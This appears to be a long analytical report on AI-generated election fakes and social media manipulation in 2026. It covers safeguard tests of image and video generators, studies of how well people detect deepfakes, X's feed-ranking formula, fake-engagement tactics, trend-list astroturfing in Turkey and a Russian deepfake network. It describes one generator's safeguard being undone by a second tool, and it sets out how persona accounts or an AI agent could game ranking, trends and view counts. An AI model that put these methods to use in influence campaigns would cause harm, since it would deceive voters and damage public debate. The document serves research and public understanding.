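The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, asked popular AI tools for deceptive election images, video or audio between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every tool produced convincing false material. The results included a fabricated raid on a voter registration drive and a fake government memo about millions of ineligible voters. Some tools complied only in part, but in one case a second company's tool undid the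 safeguard. Runway's video generator made a scene of ballot tampering with ordinary post in place of the ballots, and the second tool put the ballots back.

*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that when the Brennan Center repeated its tests on six image generators in October, OpenAI was the only company that had clearly improved. ChatGPT now answered requests for pictures of election fraud with cartoons. Google's Gemini had stopped putting a visible mark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April.

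Other tests from the same weeks do not fit this ranking neatly. Gemini refused Pearl's request for the ballot picture, while ChatGPT drew a cartoon and then made it photorealistic when he asked. ChatGPT had refused a similar follow-up request from a CNET reporter. A generator can respond differently to similar requests, so a single try is poor evidence of its policy.

NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported the 80% figure for OpenAI a week after the Brennan Center praised the company. The two findings may be compatible. OpenAI's cartoon rule covers election interference and material meant to discourage voting, but it may not cover the pictures NewsGuard requested, which were meant to support false claims about candidates.

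### Generators that anyone can download

All these safeguards depend on the developer running the generator. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical settings learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can't refuse that person's requests, close their account or check a log of what the copy has made. The person running the copy doesn't have to keep any filters or marks that came with it. OpenAI could withdraw Sora from everybody on a fixed date, but Lightricks can't recall the copies of LTX-Video already downloaded.

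Open-weight models have tended to produce worse video than closed commercial ones. The Markup's *How we tested AI generated dance videos* (2026) gave this as one reason for testing only closed commercial products in January 2026. This gap limits what a careful operator can make without a company's knowledge, but faking a blurry phone clip doesn't require the best generator.

### How well people can tell

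*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on AI video. In November 2025, 973 American adults each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them real and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. They classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers also calculated d′, a standard measure of how well people separate two categories:

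d′ = z(share of AI clips called AI) − z(share of real clips called AI)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Calling everything fake can raise plain accuracy but not d′. Pure guessing gives a d′ of 0, and the participants averaged 0.66. They showed almost no bias towards either answer.

Sarfraz and colleagues found a similar average accuracy of 60% when 87 people judged 36 silent clips, but accuracy varied widely between methods. Viewers correctly identified 79% of image-to-video clips, 49% of outpainted clips and 43% of text-to-video clips. They recognised real footage 64% of the time. Each method used a different model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. The text-to-video clips came from Veo 3, a closed commercial model, and the image-to-video clips from LTX-Video, an open one, so their scores are consistent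 with a quality gap between closed and open models. But the outpainted clips fooled viewers about half the time even though they came from an open model, Alibaba's Wan VACE, perhaps because much of each picture was real.

Other reviews also suggest that people are poor at detecting fakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis that statistically pools the results of 56 papers. Its preprint was titled *As good as chance*. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of photorealistic fake faces, many of which found that untrained people performed close to chance on high-quality examples. Help improves detection somewhat. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of research on fake faces, found 62.2% accuracy in experiments designed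 to improve detection.

Cloned voices are especially hard to detect. In an experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid, cited by Sarfraz and colleagues, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) notes that listeners fail to identify synthetic speech reliably even when they know the test is about deception. Chatbots don't reliably detect fake video either. In *AI Fools Itself* (2026), Chomnalez and Marchl report that three leading chatbots failed to recognise Sora videos without a visible mark in 78% to 95% of attempts.

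People may be better or worse at spotting fakes in their feeds than an accuracy of 60% in a laboratory suggests. Participants know that some clips are fake and look for flaws, which people scrolling through their feeds have no particular reason to do. But the experiments also remove the sound, the caption and the account name, any of which might reveal a fake.

How often viewers are right to suspect a video also depends on how many of the videos they see are fake. In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers called about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones AI-generated. If they judged 10,000 videos at those rates and only 100 were synthetic, they would correctly flag 57 fakes and wrongly flag 3,564 real videos. Fewer than 2% of the videos they flagged would be fake, so a habit of distrusting video would mostly lead them to reject real footage.

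Participants in the study by Xue and colleagues predicted their average score almost exactly, but they overestimated how well they did compared with other people, placing themselves nearly 13 percentile points too high on average. Those whose confidence in individual judgements exceeded their accuracy were also more willing to share the clips. This is a correlation with what people said they would do, so it does not show that overconfidence causes sharing.

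### How much circulates and how far it spreads

The best comparison of synthetic media with other false posts comes from Community Notes, which lets X's users attach corrections to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if users with differing views rate it helpful. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected 82,076 posts that received such notes between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to read the notes, and it identified 6,024 of the posts (7.33%) as containing AI-generated material.

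Entertainment made up 19% of the AI-generated posts, compared with 10% of the others, and politics made up 39%, compared with 47%. The AI-generated posts came from accounts with fewer followers on average, but they received 17% more reposts, 48% more likes and 40% more impressions (the views X displays) than the others.

Differences in the kinds of posts and accounts explained part of that lead. The researchers used a regression to compare posts with similar topics, media types, follower counts and other features. The lead in reposts barely changed, at 16%, but the lead in likes fell to 19% and the lead in impressions to 12%. These differences are statistically solid but modest. By comparison, posts with any kind of video were associated with 46% more reposts than posts without media. People could also share AI-generated posts more because of something the researchers did not measure, such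 as novelty.

The 7.33% covers only posts that received a helpful note, so it is not the share of all false posts that use AI. Posts that few people see seldom attract a helpful note, and harmless-looking ones may not either. The method would also count an AI-made fake as conventional if nobody writing a note realised that AI had made it. The sample therefore probably contains too few of the most convincing fakes, which matters for the finding that 77% of AI-generated posts had low believability, against 62% of the rest. Those ratings also came from a language model rather than a panel of readers.

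*Synthetic Politics* (2025) examined 24.7 million posts and 2.5 million images about the 2024 US election on X. Among users who shared AI-generated images, 10% accounted for 80% of those images, and the heaviest sharers were more likely to be bots. AI-generated images were ten times as prevalent as AI-generated text, although the text is also harder to identify.

Both datasets predate Sora 2 and Veo 3. Synthetic video has since become cheaper and more realistic, so its share of false posts has probably grown, but these studies can't show by how much.

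### Whether crude fakes do the same work

Putting a false caption on a real photograph costs nothing and takes seconds. The property developer's firm could post a picture of a fight in another town and say it happened on the playing fields. Because the picture is real, it would have no signs of AI generation, such as odd fingers or mismatched lips. If such tricks work, an operator gains little from using AI to make fakes.

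The 2024 US election gives this objection considerable support. According to PolitiFact, AI did not drive the spread of one of the campaign's major false stories, the fabricated claims about people eating pets. PolitiFact also notes that nobody repeated the fake Biden call on a similar scale. Robinson, in *Cuomo deepfaked himself*, concludes that deepfakes played no large role in that election. Public worry was out of proportion to this record. *Don't Panic Yet*, a sceptical review of generative AI in elections, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about AI-made fake content. In the Community Notes data, about 93% of the misleading posts had no identified AI content.

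Yet miscaptioning requires a suitable existing picture, and generating a fake does not. No genuine footage could have shown James Talarico's former pupil making an accusation he never made. An actor could have read the script, but anyone who knew the pupil would have seen that it wasn't him. Fact-checkers can also find and date the original of a recycled photograph, but a newly generated clip has no original for them to find.

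Generated media can also give a false story more convincing visual evidence than it already has. Rubinson and Chomnalez compared Sora's video of immigration officers detaining a toddler with the blurry, cropped picture that had originally accompanied the claim, and judged the video more realistic. They did not test whether the video would have led more people to believe or share the story. To find out, researchers would need to show comparable groups the same false claim, with a generated clip for one group, a miscaptioned photograph for another and no picture for a third. The 16% lead in reposts is not evidence of this effect, because the AI-generated and conventional posts in that study made different claims.

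Crude material is probably good enough for most false stories, and generators matter most when the lie depends on a particular person's face or voice. Operators can also combine crude methods with generated media. In October 2026 Lead Stories examined a popular video of a huge wave swallowing a ship. A detection tool traced it to Seedance 2, a generator from the Chinese company ByteDance. Copies labelled as AI-generated had been online since at least March, so somebody only had to repost the clip without the label to turn it into a fake.

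## How a social media feed chooses what to show

On most large platforms, a recommender system determines who sees a piece of fake media once it is posted. X's system is the best documented. The company has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts they don't. It released the first version in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. It published a rebuilt system in January 2026 and updated it in May. On 13 August it added the weight it gives each kind of reaction, and it has changed some of these weights since.

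### One post on its way through the feed

Suppose Margaret, the invented nurse, posts on X that people who oppose the shopping centre care more about grass than about jobs. A baker in the town follows her account and a teacher does not. When either of them opens the feed, the software goes through a series of steps, which X (2026) sets out in the guide that accompanies the code:

1. It fetches the user's recent reactions and the list of accounts they follow.
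2. It gathers candidate posts, some from those accounts and some from the rest of the platform.
3. It looks up details of each candidate, such as its text, its author and the length of any video.
4. It removes candidates that are unsuitable for this user.
5. A model predicts how the user would react to each remaining post, and the software combines the predictions into a score.
6. It adjusts the scores, sorts the posts and keeps the highest.
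7. A last check removes deleted posts and those that X has classed as spam, violence or gore.

According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, selects 50 and shows 35. The 15 spare posts replace any that fail the final check.

Thunder, a component that keeps recent posts from all users in memory, makes Margaret's post a candidate for the baker. It looks up the accounts the baker follows and returns their recent posts, without predicting what the baker would like.

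For the teacher, the post has to come through Phoenix, X's machine-learning system, which handles both retrieval and ranking. In retrieval, one neural network turns the teacher's features and past reactions into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A second network turns each post into a vector of the same length. The software then multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and it retrieves the posts with the highest totals. With vectors of only two numbers, the sums might look like this:

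teacher (0.9, 0.2) and Margaret's post (0.8, 0.1): 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

teacher (0.9, 0.2) and a cake recipe (0.1, 0.9): 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27

Margaret's post is the better match. Real vectors are much longer (256 numbers in the small demonstration model that X released in May), and nobody labels the numbers "local politics" or "baking". Training sets the numbers so that users and the posts they react to get high totals. Antipov (2026) writes in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that the August release also contains SimClusters, an older Twitter component that finds more posts by strangers.

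Retrieval matters to an operator because the feed scores a post for a user only if it has first retrieved that post, however strongly the user would have reacted.

The filters in step 4 remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, the user's own posts, posts from accounts they have blocked or muted, posts containing words they have muted, and old posts. Antipov gives the age limit as 48 hours, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the limit varies by candidate source and that a single cutoff is too simple.

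Phoenix then ranks the remaining posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. X adapted this one from Grok-1, an earlier language model from its sister company xAI. The transformer takes in the user's past reactions together with the candidate posts, but X prevents it from comparing the candidates with one another. Margaret's post therefore gets the same predictions for the baker regardless of the other candidates, so X can store up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and reuse them if the baker refreshes the feed.

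### The scoring formula

The transformer does not estimate whether a post is true, or even whether it is relevant. For each user and post, it estimates the probability of a list of reactions, and the software adds them up:

score = Σ wₐ × Pₐ

Pₐ is the predicted probability that this user will take action a on this post, and wₐ is the weight X gives that action. Likes, replies, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes, reports and taps on "not interested" have negative weights. X chooses the weights, and the model learns the probabilities from data.

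The model predicts more reactions than the 15 listed in X's guide, but published accounts disagree about how many. The documentation of the January release also listed 15, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, but codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, counted 18 probabilities and one other quantity in the January code. The guide probably groups some reactions. It has one entry for sharing, for example, while there are separate August weights for an ordinary share, a direct message and a copied link. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the August total at about sixty, far more than the published lists of weights contain, and an X user who follows each release counted 31 scores in early December.

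X multiplies each weight by the chance that a particular viewer will like or report the post, not by the number of people who have already done so. In August, people saw that a report had a weight of −234 and a like a weight of 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancelled 468 likes. X added an explanation of how the weights work to the code the next day. It also wrote that a report is on average less than a thousandth as likely as a like, so the possibility of a report takes away, on average, less than half of what the possibility of a like adds.

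Similar conversions had circulated in 2023. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* equated a reply with 27 retweets, but the reply weight was 27 times the weight of a like. Even the corrected ratio compares only the weights and does not show how many actual likes an actual reply can replace.

After adding up the predictions, the software adjusts the scores. If several posts by one author are in the running, all but the best lose part of their score:

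multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

Here k is the number of posts by the same author that rank higher. Margaret's best post keeps its full score, her second keeps 62.5%, her third keeps about 44%, and none keeps less than 25%. Posts by strangers keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. Even if the baker and the teacher had the same predicted reactions to Margaret's post, it would score a quarter less for the teacher. A final reshuffle separates very similar posts.

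The multiplier applies to each author separately, so it would not affect thirty persona accounts that each posted once. The reshuffle might affect them if their posts were alike. X has also written a rule to show only one copy when several accounts post the same image, but the rule was still switched off in early December, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, the user who counted 31 scores.

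The last check is stricter when the user does not follow the author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counted 26 tests that apply only in that case. One of them uses a spam classifier that X has set to catch as much spam as possible, which also causes more false alarms. If it flagged Margaret's post, the baker could still see it but the teacher could not. Margaret would keep getting likes from existing followers, so she would have little sign that the post had stopped reaching people who don't follow her.

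### How an argument can outrank a popular picture

Twitter's 2023 weights are no longer current, but they show how the formula can favour a post that fewer people like. landian.news' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives about −369 for a report.

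In a hypothetical example, the software is choosing whether to show the baker a photograph of the school team celebrating on the playing fields or Margaret's remark about grass and jobs. The probabilities below are invented, but the August 2026 weights come from Antipov.

| Reaction | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 | Probability, team photograph | Probability, Margaret's post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
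| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With the 2023 weights, the scores are:

photograph: 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.255

Margaret's post: 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.05 = 0.705

The baker is five times as likely to like the photograph as Margaret's post, but her post scores nearly three times as high. Almost all of its score comes from the one-in-twenty chance that he will reply. The formula counts a reply the same whether he agrees with her or tells her she should be ashamed of herself.

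A small risk of a report changes the result. If the baker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting Margaret's post, the post's score falls by 0.369 to 0.336, which is still higher than the photograph's. At 2 in 1,000, the score falls just below zero.

The 2023 formula also gave a weight of 75, according to Social Media Today, to the probability that a user replies and the author then engages with that reply. If the model had put this probability at one in a hundred for the baker, Margaret's post would have gained another 0.75. This part of the formula would have suited an AI agent, which could answer every reply across thirty accounts with far less effort than a person.

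X has since reduced the advantage of replies. With the August 2026 weights, the photograph scores 0.17 and Margaret's post 0.28, so her post still ranks first, but by a smaller margin. The same 1 in 1,000 risk of a report now lowers its score by 0.234 to 0.046, which puts the photograph first. In August, the reaction with the highest weight was copying a post's link to share it elsewhere, at 20. Replies can also reach a weight of 20 in one case. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a bonus of 15 on the reply weight for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other. If Margaret and the baker followed each other, her post would score 1.03 before accounting for the risk of a report.

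The weights keep changing. By early December, according to Mick, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. He also found labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, the ranking ignores predicted replies to a post with the reply label, which on the August weights would cut Margaret's score from 0.28 to 0.03. Mick thinks X has probably turned the labels on in the final ranking, but he could not confirm it because one switch is missing from the public code.

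A study of real feeds fits the pattern in the example. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), researchers asked 715 X users about their values and compared the posts in each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values. The mismatch showed up mainly in replies, which made up only 6.8% of the interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on what people saw next, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, said only that there was "some evidence" that the algorithm learns more from replies. The large reply weight is one possible reason. People may also reply more to posts that annoy them, in which case even a modest weight would bring them more such posts.

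An operator's post can therefore spread without persuading anybody. Neighbours who object to the shopping centre and argue with Margaret may increase her reach more than those who agree with her and scroll on.

### What likes do if nobody adds them up

The formula has no term for the number of likes a post has received, so if the property developer's firm uses a hundred persona accounts to like Margaret's post, the post's score does not rise by 100 × 0.5. Fake likes are therefore a less direct tool than many people assume, but they can still have an effect in several ways.

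One way fake reactions can affect the feed is through training. Phoenix learns to predict reactions from past ones, including any fake ones X has not removed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argued in 2023 that data matter much more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. A hundred likes are a tiny part of a day's activity on X and should barely change the model as a whole. They could matter more for its predictions about Margaret, since it has few other reactions to her posts to learn from. X has not released the live model's trained parameters, as *What's missing* notes, so outsiders can't check how large the effect is.

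Likes and replies also go into the history of the account that makes them. When a persona account likes Margaret's post, the like most immediately changes the persona's own feed, which no real person reads. When the baker replies to her, the model may predict more replies from him to posts of that kind. According to Antipov, comments in X's code indicate that a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. The ranking also counts a negative reaction only if the post appeared in the home feed of the person reacting, so a crowd that opens a post from a group chat link and reports it should have much less influence on its ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that mass reports could still affect moderation and other systems outside the formula.

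Early reactions may matter most. A new post by a little-known author has almost no record, so the software sometimes shows it to strangers as a test. In the August code, an author with fewer than 1,000 followers could have a post with fewer than 1,000 views lifted to around the 15th or 16th place in somebody's feed. By December the limit was 50,000 followers, according to Mick. He reads the code as using early likes to pick which new post gets this test, and as giving a post more ways to reach strangers once it has collected a certain number of likes. If he is right, X counts likes when it finds and tests posts, though not in its scoring formula. This is one person's reading, made with the help of Claude, but it is plausible because X's notes on its May release mention a component that fetches engagement counts for candidate posts.

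Such a trial does not guarantee a large audience. If the strangers who see Margaret's post ignore it or tap "not interested", the model has real evidence against it, and the effect of the early likes may soon fade. If they argue with her, the model also learns from their replies, and the campaign no longer has to supply all the engagement. Fake likes can also influence people directly, since a user who sees a high number under a post may take it more seriously and react instead of scrolling past.

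### TikTok, YouTube and Meta

The other large platforms describe their feeds in much less detail than X does, but the descriptions have much in common. Facebook's feed combines "connected content", from friends, groups and pages a user has chosen, with "recommended content" from elsewhere, according to Meta's *Ranking and content*. X divides posts the same way between Thunder and Phoenix retrieval. Meta also says it predicts how a user will respond to each post and ranks posts by a score based on those predictions.

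TikTok said in 2020 that its feed uses people's interactions with videos, information about the videos such as captions and sounds, and settings such as language. Watching a long video to the end was a strong signal, and an author's number of followers was not a direct factor. In 2021 the New York Times published a simplified formula from an internal TikTok document. It had nearly the same form as X's, multiplying the predicted likes, comments and playing time each by its own value and adding the results.

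Google engineers described a similar arrangement at YouTube in a 2016 paper. One network cut millions of videos down to hundreds, and a second ranked those by how long the user was expected to watch. YouTube said in 2021 that it also used clicks, shares, likes, dislikes and surveys that ask viewers whether their time was well spent.

None of these descriptions includes the current weights, so nobody outside the companies can work through an example for TikTok or YouTube as they can for X. The emphasis on watch time suggests that a fake that keeps people watching may do well on a video platform even if hardly anyone replies to it. X also has a score for finishing a video, but according to Mick, its weight was zero in early December.

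## How fake engagement moves rankings, trends and view counts

The property developer's firm wants to use its hundred persona accounts to help Margaret's post about grass and jobs. X's scoring formula does not add up likes, so the accounts can't push her post to the top of the feed just by liking it. They can still try four things, each affecting a different part of the platform.

| Route | What goes in | What the operator hopes will come out | Where it tends to fail |
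|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a post's predicted appeal | Likes, replies, reposts, follows | A better place in real users' feeds | Real users see the post and ignore it |
| Capturing a trending list | Many posts with one phrase in a short time | The phrase appears to everyone who opens the list | Nobody else takes the phrase up |
| Inflating a displayed count | Automated views | Users, journalists or paymasters take notice | The number rises without an audience |
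| Pushing a rival down | Blocks, mutes, reports | The rival's post loses reach or disappears | The platform discounts the complaints |

### Raising a post's predicted appeal

Early likes on X may get a new post shown to strangers as a test. If those likes are fake, the post's further spread depends largely on whether the strangers, not knowing this, like the post because others seem to like it.

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested how a single false vote affects real people's votes on a news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers gave 4,049 randomly chosen comments a false upvote and 1,942 a false downvote, and left the rest of about 101,000 comments alone. The first person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched comment. Comments with a false upvote also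 ended with scores 25% higher on average.

The site did not sort comments by score, so the false vote could not have moved a comment to a better position. Readers were responding to the number itself. On a platform that also shows popular posts to more people, one false vote might have a larger effect, but the experiment did not test that.

False downvotes had no lasting effect. They drew some further downvotes, but even more upvotes from readers who apparently wanted to correct them. False upvotes led readers to add their own upvotes to comments about politics, culture and business, but had no detectable effect on comments about economics or general news.

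The experiment is good evidence that fake approval can attract real approval. It is weaker evidence about large campaigns, because one vote changes a new comment's score far more than that of a post with thousands of votes. Voting for a comment also takes less commitment than reposting it under one's own name.

Persona accounts can also try to win real followers, which may help them more than likes. Once the baker follows Margaret, her recent posts automatically become candidates for his feed. *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) simulates what happens when fake accounts gain real followers. The simulated users follow one another in a network based on real Twitter accounts. At each step, a user either posts something new or re-shares a message from a short feed. Messages are more likely to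 be re-shared if they are appealing, recent and already widely shared. Each message has a quality score, and the fake accounts post low-quality messages.

The researchers then compared the feeds with and without the fake accounts:

relative quality = average quality with fake accounts ÷ average quality without them

The study varied three tactics. Infiltration means getting real users to follow the fake accounts, deception means posting messages that are unusually appealing for their quality, and flooding means posting a lot. Infiltration did the most damage and could by itself cut the average quality of what users saw by more than half. Combining it with deception and flooding brought the loss to about 70%.

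Infiltration matters most in this model because a fake account with no real followers cannot reach real users' feeds, however appealing or numerous its messages are. Surprisingly, the fake accounts did less harm when they concentrated on influential users than when they sought followers at random.

These percentages apply to the simulation and do not estimate how much of a real feed is junk. The simulated users never unfollow an account that keeps posting junk, and no moderator removes it. The simulated feed also has nothing like Phoenix, X's ranking model, which could learn that a particular user ignores Margaret. But Phoenix can also show her posts to people who don't follow her, which the simulated platform could not do.

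### Capturing a trending list

A trending list shows many people the same few phrases, chosen largely by how many recent posts contain each one. A group of fake accounts can therefore affect the list directly by posting the same phrase.

The best-documented case is from Turkey. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, described how operators had been putting phrases on Twitter's trending lists since 2015:

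1. Accounts under one operator's control posted the same phrase at about the same time.
2. Within minutes, they deleted the posts.
3. Twitter's software counted the posts anyway, and the phrase entered the trending list.
4. Real users saw the phrase there, and some of them began to post about it.

The flaw was in the third step. Twitter refreshed its trends every five minutes but never checked whether the posts it was counting still existed. The deletions also hid the campaign. Users who clicked on the trend found no fake posts to report, and researchers who collected posts afterwards found only the ones written by real people.

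Some of the accounts belonged to real people who did not know anyone else was using them. To confirm this, the researchers created an account and signed it up for a scheme they suspected of stealing passwords, which promised free followers. Over the next six months, the account posted and deleted 563 messages that the researchers had not written.

To measure the scale, the researchers used an archive of 1% of all tweets, which also recorded deletions. They first checked a sample of trends by hand and found 182 that had started this way, then trained software to find the rest. The software identified more than 19,000 fake trends and more than 108,000 accounts that had promoted them. The fake trends made up at least 47% of the top five daily trends in Turkey and at least 20% of the top ten global trends.

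After reaching the list, the phrases drew very different responses from the public. One fake trend advertised a café in Samsun, and only the controlled accounts ever mentioned it. Popular users adopted another, a slogan for a candidate in Istanbul's 2019 election rerun, and spread it widely. A third, meaning "Syrians get out", caused a real public argument.

The last of these trends also misled academics. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) reports that at least five social media studies attributed the anti-Syrian slogan to ordinary users because the posts that launched it were gone.

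Elmas and his colleagues told Twitter about the flaw in July 2019, and Twitter acknowledged the attacks. They told Twitter again in June 2020, and it promised to pass the details to the relevant team. The attacks were still going on in February 2021.

Fake trends were still appearing in 2023, in Brazil and the United States as well as Turkey. By then Elmas had identified about 29,000 fake trends and 212,000 accounts from 2015 to 2022. Twitter had removed or locked large numbers of the accounts six or seven times (the paper gives both figures), but the operators soon replaced them with accounts created years earlier. Twitter had suspended only about 22% of the 195,116 accounts he found in the 1% sample. In February 2023, some 200 accounts pushed a phrase meaning "Elon Musk ruined Twitter" to first place in Turkey and eighth worldwide.

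These purges did little because they removed accounts but left the flaw in place. Twitter could have stopped this version of the attack by ignoring deleted posts, although operators could then have left their posts up and risked discovery.

It is unclear whether the same trick still works in 2026. Elmas's count ends in 2022, and the X data it relied on has since become harder and more expensive to get. Trending lists may also matter less to an operator now that many users see a personalised feed first.

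### Inflating the number under a post

In autumn 2026, a Russian-linked network called Matryoshka published videos on X in which famous Americans appeared to denounce the Democratic Party. The displayed view counts reached the hundreds of thousands, but their real audience was probably much smaller.

The Matryoshka network is named after the Russian nesting doll. Antibot4Navalny (also known as Bot Blocker), a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, chose the name because the network's accounts hide behind one another. Other researchers call it Operation Overload. It has targeted elections in several countries since 2024, usually with short videos that carry the logo of a real news organisation.

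The network was active in Sweden a month before the American videos appeared. Nazari and Smirnova describe how it works there in *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*. A seed account publishes a video and tags news organisations. Other accounts like and repost the video and add views. Each account typically publishes or boosts a single item and then becomes inactive.

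The American campaign became visible on 11 and 12 September, when at least eight posts appeared on X with two celebrity videos each. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) reported Antibot4Navalny's findings on these 16 videos, which carried a CNN logo and featured Julia Roberts, Sarah Jessica Parker and Christopher Lloyd, among others. In most of them, the supposed celebrity had learned something so disturbing about the Democrats that voting for them was now impossible, and asked viewers to share the clip. Some attacked particular candidates, such as Roy Cooper, who was running for the Senate in North Carolina.

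According to Lautman (2026), in *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms*, the network took real footage of the celebrities, altered the sound and added the logo. This meant it did not have to generate whole videos. By mid-October the videos also featured Robert De Niro and Cher, and scores of other clips contained false allegations against Democratic candidates, according to the Bloomberg report that Political Wire quoted.

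On 21 October, Politico reported that two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, had received a classified report on Russian interference. They said it described Moscow using AI tools to undermine trust in individual candidates and the elections. The report remains classified, so public attribution of the videos still depends mainly on researchers who recognise the network's habits.

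#### Two hundred thousand views in an hour

Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the deepfake clips could collect up to 200,000 views in their first hour and then gained no more. The posts drew almost no likes or reposts. The Stochastic Parrot credits Antibot4Navalny with observing the same pattern, so the two reports may rest on one set of observations.

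The Swedish figures provide some separate support. Nazari and Smirnova found that individual posts displayed between 133,000 and 211,000 views, and concluded that a substantial share probably came from fake accounts. The same posts had between 263 and 397 reposts, or roughly one to three per thousand views. That ratio alone is weak evidence of fake views, since most people who see a post never repost it.

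The sudden stop is better evidence. A post with a real audience usually gains views for hours or days, as people in different time zones open the app and reposts bring it to new groups, so its count slows gradually. A count that shoots up and then freezes looks more like a batch of automated views that has ended. X could also cause a sharp stop by restricting a post after an hour, but that would not explain why the post got almost no likes from the 200,000 viewers who had supposedly already seen it.

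The estimate of a few thousand real users is much less certain. The Stochastic Parrot credits it to Mother Jones but doesn't give the method behind it. If each person saw the post once, 3,000 people would account for 1.5% of the 200,000 displayed views, and 10,000 would account for 5%. So even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of three, almost none of the views came from real people.

The gap makes the displayed count useless for measuring this network's reach, but does not mean that nobody saw the videos. Several thousand people is a larger audience than most posts get, and the campaign published scores of clips.

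The extra views probably did little for the videos' ranking, because X ranks posts by predicted reactions such as likes and replies, which the bots mostly did not supply. Inflated counts could even have hurt, because X's August code reserved the trial in strangers' feeds for posts with fewer than 1,000 views. If X applies that limit to the displayed count, a post with 200,000 fake views was no longer eligible.

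#### Why inflate a count that the ranking ignores

Users may think a video is worth watching because its numbers are high, just as the false upvotes influenced users on the news site. Journalists may also think a fake is important enough to report because of its high numbers. Matryoshka's posts tag news organisations, and the network sent its Swedish videos to TjekDet, a Danish fact-checking organisation. Nazari and Smirnova suspect that the network is partly trying to provoke coverage, because a debunking can spread the false story to people the network could not reach itself. They advise journalists not to repeat the claims unnecessarily. Fact-checkers also lose time checking the fakes.

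The inflated view counts may also be meant for the people who pay for the campaign. A contractor can put "200,000 views" in a progress report whether or not anyone watched, though there is no direct evidence that this is why the counts are inflated.

Very occasionally, one of the network's videos reaches a wide audience. *A Russian fake news ring was struggling then it targeted USAID* (Oremus and Jiménez, 2025) describes an analysis of 135 pro-Kremlin posts from the operation, which found that 134 largely failed to spread and got their likes and reposts mostly from bots. The exception, which Elon Musk reposted, was a February 2025 video falsely claiming that USAID, the American foreign aid agency, had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine.

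The Insider's *Fake video about USAID shutdown shared by Elon Musk* reported more than 13 million views for the video and another 12 million for a thread summarising it. The article adds these to get a reach of over 25 million, although both figures count views rather than people. Even so, the video got far more views than the other 134 posts because one real person with a huge following shared it. Fake accounts had at most kept it in circulation until Musk found it. Experts told Oremus and Jiménez that one such success probably justifies the whole campaign to its funders, since AI has made the failures so cheap.

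Storm-1516, the group behind the fake accusation against James Talarico, depends on this kind of help from the start. It invents a story, places it online and has influencers introduce it to communities that are inclined to believe it. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University measured the result for 11 invented stories about President Zelensky's supposed extravagance, which they discussed with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. They chose stories with telltale words, such as "Cartier", that almost nobody had used about Zelensky before, and calculated:

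share of the conversation = posts on X that mention Zelensky and the telltale word ÷ all posts that mention Zelensky

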